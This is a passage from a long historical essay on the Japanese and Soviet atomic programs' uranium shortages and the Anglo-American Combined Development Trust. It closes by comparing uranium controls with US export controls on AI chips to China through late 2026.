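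560 kg × 0.85 × 0.0071 ≈ 3.4 kg

FAS's *Nuclear Weapons Program* puts the cargo's uranium-235 content at 3.5 kg, about a fifth of what one bomb needed. Even with perfect separation, that would have been only about a fifteenth of the roughly 51 kg in the Hiroshima bomb. The oxide is believed to have gone to Oak Ridge. A US Energy Department archivist quoted in the Los Angeles Times thought it possible, though not probable, that some of it ended up in the Hiroshima bomb. Mallinckrodt, at its full capacity of 150 tons a month, could have refined the whole cargo in about three hours.

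### Why the uranium stayed unseparated

Riken tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, in which lighter gas molecules tend to drift toward a hot surface. Masa Takeuchi, who had studied cosmic rays, built a column about five meters high. It consisted of a copper pipe heated to 400 °C inside a second pipe, with uranium hexafluoride gas filling the 2 mm gap between them. Water kept the outer pipe at 60 °C. Molecules containing uranium-235 were supposed to collect near the hot pipe and rise with the gas there, while heavier molecules sank along the cool pipe, so that the gas at the top would gradually become richer in uranium-235.

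Takeuchi finished the column in November 1943 but found that it heated unevenly, and the repairs took until March 1944. Kigoshi, who had to make the hexafluoride, produced his first crystals, the size of a grain of rice, in January 1944. The separation experiments began on 20 July.

Yamazaki records six fillings by early 1945, each of 450 grams of uranium hexafluoride. The total of 2.7 kg contained about 1.8 kg of uranium. Korea's Kikune mine alone had supplied more than a hundred times as much, so a shortage of ore cannot explain why the experiment failed.

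Physicists tested the gas with a small cyclotron in early 1945 and found no enrichment. An air raid burned down the building and destroyed the column in the early hours of 14 April. Nishina had the surviving samples tested again on 10 May, with the same result, and stopped the project five days later. The column was not working even before the raid, which is sometimes blamed for the failure.

Even a working column would have been far too small. The Los Angeles Times reports that Takeuchi's diary gives a planned production rate of 300 milligrams a day. If that had all been bomb-grade uranium, producing the 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken nearly 600 years. The Americans also used thermal diffusion, but only to partially enrich uranium that other plants then enriched further.

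The Navy's project had not reached the testing stage. Shimizu (1982), in *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima*, recalls that the Kyoto group completed the basic design of a centrifuge a few months before the war ended. Nobody built it, because air raids had destroyed nearly all the industry capable of the work. The group did turn some of its uranium oxide into pure metal powder. According to Masaike's *原子核物理学の黎明*, American troops later seized 16 packages of uranium metal from the house of an acquaintance of Arakatsu.

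A pile running on natural uranium would not have required isotope separation, but Japan had no suitable moderator. FAS suggests that an industrial plant at Hungnam, on the Korean coast, may have made small quantities of heavy water. Chicago Pile 3 needed 6.3 tons of heavy water and 2.5 tons of uranium metal, more than twice as much uranium as Japan had by even the highest estimate. Graphite piles needed still more uranium. The lack of ore was therefore a real obstacle to building a pile, as was the lack of a moderator.

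### Whether more ore would have helped

Japan's enrichment work faced technical problems as well as a shortage of uranium. Even if ten tons of oxide had arrived in 1943, Kigoshi would still have had to learn to make hexafluoride, and Takeuchi would have had only one column, which was defective. The Navy blamed the shortage. At a meeting with Arakatsu's group on 21 July 1945, its representatives said that nothing could be done without uranium, and the project ended there. The museum also calls procurement the major obstacle to enrichment.

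Better organization might have helped more. Shapley (1978) writes in *Nuclear Weapons History* that Takeuchi needed 18 months to build his apparatus, while American physicists set up comparable experiments in weeks. A colleague who had already done small-scale thermal diffusion was never assigned to the work. The Army promised Nishina priority for materials in 1943, but neither the Army nor the Navy paid for anything like a separation plant. The Kyoto group received 600,000 yen in 1943 and spent part of it on a cyclotron. Arakatsu received a further grant of 30,000 yen on 8 September 1945, after the surrender, and returned it.

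The scientists were not in a hurry either. When Nishina recruited Kigoshi, he told him that uranium research would keep him out of the fighting. Arakatsu later said that he had accepted the Navy's work to protect young researchers from being sent to the front. Shapley is skeptical of these postwar explanations and points out that the scientists kept the research going when they could have let it lapse. The explanations and Shapley's point may both be true, since a slow project protected researchers only as long as it continued.

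More ore could still have mattered indirectly, by making officials more willing to invest. A committee of physicists advising the Navy concluded in March 1943 that Japan would need about ten years to make a bomb, and the lack of uranium probably contributed to that estimate. But Germany had hundreds of tons of uranium, and its government did not pay for a bomb either. Japan, like Germany, would most likely have left most of such a stock unused. Ore would have become the main limit only after Japan had learned to separate isotopes on a large scale.

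### The Hungnam story

In October 1946 the *Atlanta Constitution* published a story by David Snell, a reporter who had been an Army investigator in Korea. An unnamed Japanese officer had told him that Japan tested an atomic bomb on 12 August 1945, on an island off Hungnam. The officer said the Japanese had moved their work to Korea to escape American bombing and destroyed the plant hours before Soviet troops arrived. Wilcox revived the story in his book *Japan's Secret War*, which cites American intelligence reports of rumors about atomic research at Hungnam.

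Investigators questioned Japanese sources again after the article appeared, and at least two said the plant had nothing to do with atomic research. The historian Akira Yamada told the Associated Press that he knew of no document about such a program and no participant who had come forward, the Los Angeles Times reports. Japan's secret chemical and biological weapons research, by contrast, did come to light. In *Secret Weapons and World War II*, Walter Grunden allows that there may have been an explosion that day but does not think it was nuclear, according to History News Network's *Japan & Germany Wanted The Bomb, but Were Slow to Develop It*.

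After the surrender, Groves sent Robert Furman to look for atomic work in Japan and Korea, and Furman found nothing on the scale of Oak Ridge. His search is weaker evidence about Hungnam because Soviet forces controlled the area. North Korea later mined uranium in the region, which has helped the story persist, but the presence of ore does not show that anyone enriched it in 1945.

The shortage of material is a stronger objection. Yamazaki thinks Japan had at most a ton of natural uranium, which would contain about 7 kg of uranium-235, a seventh of the amount in the Hiroshima bomb. A plutonium bomb would have required a large pile, and there is no sign that Japan built one. In May, the Army had also given up on isotope separation, partly because it had concluded that the enemy could not do it either. According to one account that Shapley cites, officials summoned Nishina the morning after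 Hiroshima, five days before the supposed test, and asked whether Japan could have an atomic bomb in six months.

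## The Anglo-American attempt to control the world's uranium, and how the Soviet Union got past it

By December 1942 the US Army had contracted for nearly all the uranium it expected to need by mid-1944. Groves kept buying because he wanted a reserve for the years after the war and wanted to keep uranium away from other countries, above all the Soviet Union.

### The survey and the Trust

Groves first had to find out where the world's uranium was. He gave the job to a secret New York office called the Murray Hill Area. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) describes how the office's staff read tens of thousands of documents, most of them in foreign languages, and compiled information on more than fifty countries. They also looked for thorium, because a pile can turn it into uranium-233, another possible bomb material.

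Roosevelt and Churchill created the Combined Development Trust on 13 June 1944 to buy up uranium ore. It operated outside the United States, Britain, the Dominions, India and Burma. Groves chaired the Trust, which reported to the Combined Policy Committee, a body the two leaders had set up in 1943 to coordinate their countries' atomic work. The British trustees were Charles Hambro, who ran Britain's raw materials mission in Washington, and Frank Lee of the Treasury. George Bateman represented Canada.

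Before he resigned at the end of 1947, Groves deposited $37.5 million for the Trust in a special account that was exempt from the usual audits. That is more than the $27.6 million the Manhattan District spent on raw materials, though the two sums probably overlap. Congress knew nothing about the Trust. In early 1947 Lilienthal, the head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission, told a British diplomat that the law now required the commission to disclose the Trust, according to his *Memorandum by the Chairman-Designate of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal)*.

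The Trust aimed to do far more than supply bomb plants. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* for December 1945, Groves said the Trust's policy was to seek exclusive control of all deposits, wherever they were, and the committee approved. The Trust was trying to secure all the uranium in Portugal, where the deposits were big enough for another country to do "extensive experimental work". In July 1945, the United States had signed an agreement with Brazil to control its thorium-bearing monazite. Britain was negotiating with Travancore, a princely state in southern India, which had stopped mining monazite in the meantime.

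### The agreement with Belgium

Shinkolobwe was still the most important deposit. In the autumn of 1943 Groves tried to have the mine reopened and its output sold to the United States. Sengier thought the mine could yield another 9,100 tons of ore containing 50% to 60% oxide. Repairs and pumping would cost about $350,000, and diverting electricity from the copper mines another $200,000.

The British led the negotiations because British investors held 30% of Union Minière's shares and the Belgian government in exile was in London. The two sides reached a deal in May 1944. *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (Spaak, 1944) set out the final terms on 26 September, three weeks after the liberation of Brussels.

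Belgium guaranteed delivery of ore containing about 1,560 tons of oxide, slightly more than the Army's 1942 target. The Americans and British promised to take all of it and to help the company get equipment for the mine. They also received first refusal on all Congo uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterward. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and ordinary industry but could not use the ore for energy without American and British consent. In return, if the two governments ever used the ore for commercial power, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". The agreement later helped finance Belgium's nuclear energy program.

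The museum dates this agreement to 1945 and says it gave the Trust exclusive rights. A right of first refusal is weaker, because the buyer must keep agreeing to purchases. In practice, the Trust bought the mine's whole output under contract until 1956.

By late 1945 Sengier's company was in a stronger bargaining position than in 1942, when it had one large customer and a warehouse full of unsold ore. Its sales subsidiary, African Metals, insisted on tying the price in two new contracts to gold. American law did not allow this, so Britain accepted a gold clause for its half of the cost and the United States paid a 15% premium on its half.

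### Dividing the ore with Britain

Britain paid half the Trust's costs but received none of the wartime ore. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee allocated all of it to the United States until the end of the war, although the British members pointed out that this would leave their country without a reserve. That October, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, Britain announced plans for its own research pile. An American official immediately guessed that Britain would soon ask for ore.

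In early 1946, the British asked for an equal split of the uranium between the United States on one side and Britain and Canada on the other, backdated to Japan's surrender. The proposal appears in the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. Groves and James Chadwick, the senior British scientist on the project, agreed on a compromise. The United States kept everything delivered up to the end of March 1946 and shared later deliveries equally with Britain.

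The starting date made a large difference. Ore containing 770 tons of oxide had arrived between the surrender and the end of March, so Britain and Canada gave up half of that, 385 tons. But new machinery was raising the mine's output, and the next three months brought 1,786 tons, half of which was 893 tons. In July the two governments also agreed that each would pay only for the ore it received, backdated to the surrender, so Britain got back the money it had paid for ore that went to America.

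Britain could insist on a share of the ore because the Trust was a joint buyer and Britain had influence over Union Minière. The Americans held technical knowledge that Britain wanted, and in 1946 Congress restricted its release. By 1947 the United States wanted to move most of the British stockpile to North America and limit new British supplies to what the country consumed, according to State Department notes from that year. Officials thought they should not make uranium a condition of American aid to Europe or offer to trade information for the ore. According to History Commons, a British file contains complaints about slow American deliveries and reports of stockpiling by both countries.

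### The bombing of Oranienburg

In Germany, the Americans tried to remove or destroy what the Soviet army was about to capture. They took the Belgian uranium from Stassfurt, but they could not reach the Auer works at Oranienburg before Soviet troops did. Groves therefore asked General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, to have the plant bombed.

Schüttmann and Schnatz reconstruct the raid from air force records. The US Eighth Air Force had planned a routine attack on oil plants for 15 March 1945 when General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe, sent a top-priority request. His staff chose the targets, the bombs and the direction of attack, which they normally left to the Eighth Air Force. In about half an hour, 612 bombers, more than three times as many as in the raid on Vemork, dropped some 1,530 tons of bombs.

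The official target was a rail yard. One of the two aiming points was at its southeastern exit, where the Auer works stood on both sides of the tracks. The works were not on the target lists, and a simultaneous raid on the German army headquarters at Zossen helped hide the purpose of the attack.

The orders called for an unusually large number of delayed-action bombs, with fuses of up to 12 hours. Schüttmann and Schnatz estimate the number at about 3,800. They conclude that the planners wanted to obstruct the cleanup and ask whether the planners also hoped to kill Auer's scientists, but cite no order to that effect. Unexploded bombs forced evacuations in Oranienburg about 50 times between 1969 and 1998.

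Auer estimated the damage at 61 million marks, including 37 million for lost stocks. Even so, Soviet experts who reached the plant on 21 April found very pure uranium oxide and shipped it home. They also took usable equipment, 125 tons of thorium compounds, and 900 tons of monazite.

The Soviet Union also gained Auer's expertise despite the bombing. Riehl, the company's head of research, went there with his colleagues and built a uranium plant in an old munitions works at Elektrostal, near Moscow. When Soviet officers showed him the ruins at Oranienburg, he noticed them exchanging knowing looks, but he realized only much later that the raid had been directed at the Soviets.

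### What the Trust thought it controlled

On 3 December, Groves (1945) reported the results of the survey in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*. He divided the world's uranium into three classes.

| Uranium | Trust countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large, lower-grade deposits suitable for early commercial use | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
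| Large, low-grade deposits usable in ten years or more, regardless of cost | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

Groves's 97% figure described current production, but later accounts often quote it alone and apply it to all known uranium. For example, the historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Trust monopolized 97% of the world's known uranium. In the class where cost did not matter, the Trust countries held only about a third of the uranium, and Groves told his superiors that complete control was impossible.

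Groves assumed that an atomic project could work with as little as 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If he was right, keeping other countries from getting enough was also very difficult. Joachimsthal alone could have produced that much in five to seven years at its prewar rate.

### The forecasts

In the autumn of 1945, Groves gave three different ranges for how long a Soviet bomb would take, although he is often said to have predicted 20 years. The table compares his ranges with other forecasts that Gordin collected.

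| Forecaster | When | Time needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, at the War Department | September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5–20 years, depending on effort | 1950–65 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15–20 years if in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
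| CIA | September 1948 | 2–5 years | mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of these dates.

Ore was only one reason for Groves's confidence. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, attributes his forecast to a low opinion of Soviet industry, which American executives encouraged. In May 1945 a DuPont official told him that Soviet workers at an ammonia plant had let the machinery "pound itself to death". The vice president of Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant without American know-how.

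DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, was closer to the truth when he estimated that the Soviet Union would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if it had the basic plans. Soviet spies had obtained much information about the American project, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium. Groves knew about the spying but apparently did not allow for it. In June 1948 he still wrote that the Soviets could not build a bomb within ten years of Japan's surrender, even with complete American blueprints.

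### Where the Soviet Union found uranium

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet Union was short of uranium. Mellor (2021), in *Soviet uranium boosters*, traces the shortage to the years after the 1917 revolution, when the Bolsheviks suppressed private prospecting and the country lost access to foreign investment. Russia's first radium mine, Tiuia-Muiun in present-day Kyrgyzstan, closed in 1936 after miners hit groundwater. Geologists had found a better deposit at Taboshar, in Tajikistan, by tracing a radioactive rock in a museum collection back to its source, but that ore was also poor. At the end of 1940 Soviet scientists had 1.5 tons of uranium.

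Stalin's government reopened Taboshar during the war and searched widely in 1943 and 1944 without finding anything new. The secret police, the NKVD, then took over the mines and forced prisoners to work in them. By the spring of 1945 it had 430 tons of ore, about as much as the Congo had shipped to the United States every month in the winter of 1942–43. Tiuia-Muiun's ore had ranged from 0.14% to 4.52% oxide. At those grades, the 430 tons would have contained between 0.6 and 19 tons of oxide, far less than the 100 tons Groves considered necessary.

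On 23 March 1945, eight days after the Oranienburg raid, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, proposed sending teams to search Germany for atomic technology and scientists. *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000) reports that nearly 40 Soviet atomic scientists eventually went, when the country's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff. In Vienna they found almost 340 kg of uranium metal. The Soviet Union had made its first kilogram only the previous autumn.

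The most valuable find was more than 100 tons of uranium oxide that the physicists Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin tracked down at Neustadt-Glewe, northwest of Berlin. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, later told Khariton that the find had saved the project about a year. If the material was black oxide, 100 tons contained about 85 tons of uranium.

Kurchatov's group started up F-1, the first Soviet pile, in Moscow on 25 December 1946. It was a graphite pile with about 50 tons of uranium, roughly a third more than Chicago Pile 1 held. The German oxide contained more than enough uranium to fill it. According to Reed, F-1's design was based on plans of a Hanford pile that Soviet spies had obtained.

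A production reactor needed much more uranium, and so did later reactors. Most of the early ore came from Czechoslovakia and the Soviet zone of Germany, while the NKVD developed mines in Central Asia. According to the museum's account, the Soviet Union first had enough ore for industrial-scale work in 1948. Western governments had little idea how much it was mining.

### Why the survey was misleading

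Groves wrote that the Soviet Union probably could not use poor ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded", but he did not take seriously enough the possibility that it would disregard them. That month the Combined Policy Committee heard that using low-grade Soviet deposits would require "a revolution in extraction technique". Groves added that there was no evidence of rich ones.

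The Army's own work in Colorado should have made him more cautious. It showed that uranium could be extracted from ore containing only about 0.25% oxide, although Colorado was an easier case because vanadium miners had already dug up the ore. At that grade, filling a pile the size of one at Hanford would take about 107,000 tons of ore even if no uranium was lost, four times the weight of all the African ore the Americans had processed by 1947. No mining company would have attempted this at 1930s prices, but Stalin could use forced labor, take factories from occupied countries and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population.

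Groves's letter also does not mention Czechoslovakia or Germany. The Saxon deposits were in the same mountains as Joachimsthal, just across the border. Joachimsthal's small prewar output was a poor guide to how much uranium a government could extract from the region with enough workers and money.

The survey could include only uranium that had already been discovered, and before the war there had been little reason to look for it. Once governments offered special incentives, prospectors found more than 20,000 occurrences of uranium in North America alone, according to Hansen's *World uranium resources*. World production had reached 34,000 tons by 1959, and prices fell when military buying declined.

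American and British officials took years to realize this. In 1946, Groves approved a reactor that would make new plutonium fuel while generating electricity, because he expected uranium to stay scarce, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Uranium Trail Leads to Idaho*. The Australian foreign ministry's *Minutes of meeting of prime ministers* records that Lord Portal, who ran Britain's atomic production program, told Commonwealth ministers that year that previous estimates of supply had been too optimistic.

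The Congo remained an important source of uranium for several years. According to The Conversation, it supplied 1,440 of the 1,577 tons of uranium concentrate that the United States obtained in 1947. Its share was still about three-quarters in 1951. By the late 1950s the United States no longer depended on Congolese uranium. Union Minière sealed the Shinkolobwe mine with concrete before the Congo became independent in 1960.

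### How much time the shortage cost the Soviet Union

Gordin lists the lack of uranium among the factors that most slowed the Soviet bomb, and Mellor writes that it stalled the program for the first few years after the war. Kurchatov's estimate that 100 tons of oxide saved a year supports them, because it implies that a shortage of similar size could have delayed the bomb by a year.

Schüttmann and Schnatz write that German uranium and German experts helped the Soviet Union finish its bomb a year ahead of its original plan. That claim is hard to reconcile with the schedule the Soviet government set in June 1946, which called for a plutonium bomb by the beginning of 1948, about 20 months before the first Soviet test. A shortage of ore may explain part of the delay, but the schedule was very ambitious, and the Soviets also had to build their first reactor and plutonium plant.

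In the summer of 1945 the Soviet Union had enough uranium oxide for the F-1 pile, so a lack of ore probably did not delay it after that. Starting the pile still took almost a year and a half. During that time Riehl's plant had to learn to make pure uranium metal in quantity, and other factories had to produce nuclear-grade graphite.

The shortage is more likely to have slowed the next stage, when the first production reactor needed its uranium. But the Soviet Union took 32 months to get from F-1 to its first bomb test, almost exactly as long as the Americans took to get from Chicago Pile 1 to theirs, so a delay of several years after F-1 is unlikely. A shorter delay is still possible, because the Soviets had stolen information about the American bomb and might have been faster if they had had more uranium.

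A delay of several months to a year is therefore plausible. The removal of the Belgian uranium from Stassfurt probably contributed more to it than the Trust's purchases did. The Stassfurt stock was in the future Soviet zone, and even the lower estimate of 340 tons of oxide would have been enough for both F-1 and a production pile as large as one at Hanford, which together needed about 326 tons. The Soviet army could not reach the Congo's ore, so the Soviet Union could have obtained it only if Belgium had been willing to sell.

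## AI chips compared with uranium and heavy water

Training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialized chips, which very few companies can make. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. People who want governments to control advanced AI often compare the chips with uranium. As with the wartime materials, the effect of restrictions depends on whether a few governments can cut off the supply. It also depends on whether a shortage of chips is what most limits Chinese AI, or whether developers can work around it.

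### How AI chips are made

An AI chip performs a huge number of simple calculations at the same time. Developers connect thousands of these chips to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model gives good answers. They need more chips to run the finished model for users. The computing power used for training and running models is called compute.

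*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that Nvidia, an American company, had over 90% of the market for designing the graphics processors used in data centers. Nvidia relies on other companies to make the chips, mainly TSMC in Taiwan, which in 2020 did about 90% of the contract manufacturing at the most advanced levels. TSMC prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same package that supply data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of this memory.

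This supply chain is narrower than the uranium market was. In 1940 there were three known rich deposits, and a buyer needed only one. An AI chip has to pass through every step, so blocking any one step stops production. But much of the chain lies outside the United States. The US government extends its rules to chips made abroad with American technology, and it depends on the cooperation of countries such as Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan.

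### The export controls in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes how they have expanded unevenly since October 2022. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

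In the meantime the United States made some chip sales to China easier. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January, officials decide case by case whether to license exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Previously, they refused such licenses by default. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with.

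The exporter must also certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of any given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number American customers have received. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. Officials still refuse licenses by default for more powerful chips, for sales through third countries and for Chinese companies' sites abroad.

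Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an agency press release that such sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government also gains directly from its 25% tariff on the chips, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

The latest change deals with chips that never enter China but that companies there can rent and use over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a license to supply advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides significant compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means a total processing performance above 12,000,000, counted across linked data centers, or about 570 chips at the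 January limit. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt.

The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of diversion, unless the recipient is an American company. The agency's summary lists no change to the January policy. An exporter can therefore still apply to sell H200s to a company in China, while a data center in Malaysia needs a license to rent large amounts of compute to the same company.

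### The case for treating chips like uranium

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to control. It is detectable, since a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and only about 140 data centers with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and multiplying by their speed. So few companies supply it that a handful of governments can regulate them all.

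In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Miners and refiners turn ore into a concentrate, which a plant enriches to a level suited to a power station or a bomb. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models of greater or lesser ability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and their products can be useful or dangerous. They suggest tracking chips from the factory to the data center, much as inspectors track uranium with serial numbers, records and site visits. They think this might even be easier for chips, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each type of nuclear equipment that exporting countries jointly control has between 6 and 59.

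They also list ways the analogy fails. Chips are not radioactive, so border guards cannot find them with detectors. A more serious problem is that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can use the model without the compute that went into training it. The nuclear case had no equivalent, since a bomb design is of little use without the material.

They add in a footnote that a chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge for enriching uranium, and a data center to an enrichment plant. If that comparison holds, the wartime history makes a stronger case for controlling chips than for controlling ore. Isotope separation limited how soon the Hiroshima bomb could be ready, while ore piled up in warehouses, and Japan could not enrich even the little uranium it had. A country able to keep its rivals from having working separation plants would have had far more power over them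 than the owner of a mine.

Detecting a data center is also easier than finding out what it is for. Groves's analysts could estimate output at Joachimsthal from its waste heaps because they knew the mine produced uranium. A large data center may be training a model, running one for customers or doing work unrelated to AI. The Alsos team had similar trouble working out what Auer's thorium was for.

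### Objections to the analogy

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons for rejecting the comparison. AI has uses throughout the economy, while the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Governments also cannot withhold any input to AI as they can withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips and Chinese companies may learn to make their own. Lastly, even one crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position in the world, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

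The second reason, which contrasts AI with a technology that depends on scarce raw materials found in few places, overstates how easy uranium was to control. The Anglo-American attempt to monopolize uranium failed because governments found plenty of it once they looked. Plutonium, enriched uranium and advanced chips are all scarce because they are hard to make. The article argues more convincingly that the current leaders' dominance of chipmaking is temporary. It concludes that export controls only delay other countries, and denying uranium to the Soviet Union also achieved a delay at most.

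Chatham House, a British think tank, criticizes American policy. It doubts that chips are a lasting chokepoint, because smuggling is reportedly widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. It adds that countries also benefit from spreading AI through their economies, which does not always require the largest models. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a much lower price than its American rivals. Chatham House acknowledges evidence that the controls limit Chinese companies' compute, and recommends combining them with other measures, including checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. Seven months later, the November rule required data centers to investigate their customers' ownership.

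*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They point to many differences: AI is mostly software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and governments do not agree on its dangers as they did on those of the bomb after Hiroshima. Hatz still defends the comparison, arguing that it supplies concepts such as deterrence and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One such warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy that the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

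The differences between AI chips and uranium or heavy water can offer useful lessons. That is a good reason to study nuclear history, but it does little to support the claim that controlling chips will work. If every difference counts as a useful lesson, none can count against the analogy. Someone deciding whether to restrict chips needs to know which differences would make the restriction fail.

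### Are chips what holds Chinese AI back?

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had never acknowledged this before. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reports that senators from both parties pressed him on how much he had known. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

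Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled them, and that the Justice Department was also investigating. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). All three countries are on the November rule's list.

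Smuggling shows that some chips get past the controls, but it also suggests that the controls work to some extent, since nobody would pay a smuggler for chips that were easy to buy. How well they work depends on how many chips get through, which Huang's admission does not establish. Remote access makes the total even harder to estimate, because the chips stay outside China and may have reached the data center legally.

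China can also get around the controls by making its own chips. Chatham House points to the Mate 60 Pro, a phone that the Chinese company Huawei released in 2023 despite American restrictions on its access to 5G technology. Some analysts think factories could make high-end chips without ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, though much less efficiently. But the phone is weak evidence about AI chips, which are larger and which developers need by the tens of thousands. German industry similarly knew how to make uranium metal but never made nearly enough for a production pile.

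In December 2025 David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, said that China was rejecting Nvidia's H200 chip, as Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* when the January rule appeared. This could mean that Chinese developers had enough compute. It could equally mean that their government accepted a temporary shortage to give Chinese chipmakers a market, as a country might if it expected its supplier to cut it off again.

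Comparing Chinese models with American ones gives a more direct measure of progress. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days it took open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to match earlier scores by the best closed models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) had put the usual gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete.

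A lag of three months does not show that the controls have failed, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. The lag also has causes other than the controls, since the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind even though Amazon can buy all the advanced chips it can afford. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for models of different years, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was designed.

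The lag also measures only the best model a country can build, not how widely its companies can use it. Most AI compute goes into running models, so a chip shortage could leave Chinese developers close behind in ability but unable to serve as many customers or run as many copies. The wartime programs offer no real parallel, because a working bomb design was very valuable even to a country that could make only a few bombs.

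### Better algorithms as a substitute for chips

Developers who are short of chips can compensate by using the ones they have more efficiently. Chatham House attributes DeepSeek's low costs to better memory management and artificially generated training data rather than to the most advanced chips. An older example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. According to Sastry and colleagues, its inventors used about as much data and compute as was already available, but the design made later training significantly more efficient.

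Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. This means that a model that takes 600 units of compute to train today would take 100 units a year from now. If a developer has only 1/R of a rival's compute and relies entirely on this progress to catch up, the time it needs in years is:

t = ln R / ln 6

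| Rival's advantage in compute | Time needed to match its current model |
|---|---|
| 1.6 times | 3 months |
| 2 times | 5 months |
| 5 times | 11 months |
| 10 times | 15 months |

By this calculation, Kimi's lag of 93 days corresponds to a disadvantage of only about 1.6 times. If Chinese developers had a tenth of the compute for training, something else must have closed most of the gap. They might have better algorithms, train on the output of American models, or have more chips than the controls are supposed to allow. The lag alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart, and the estimate of sixfold progress is an average that may not hold for every company.

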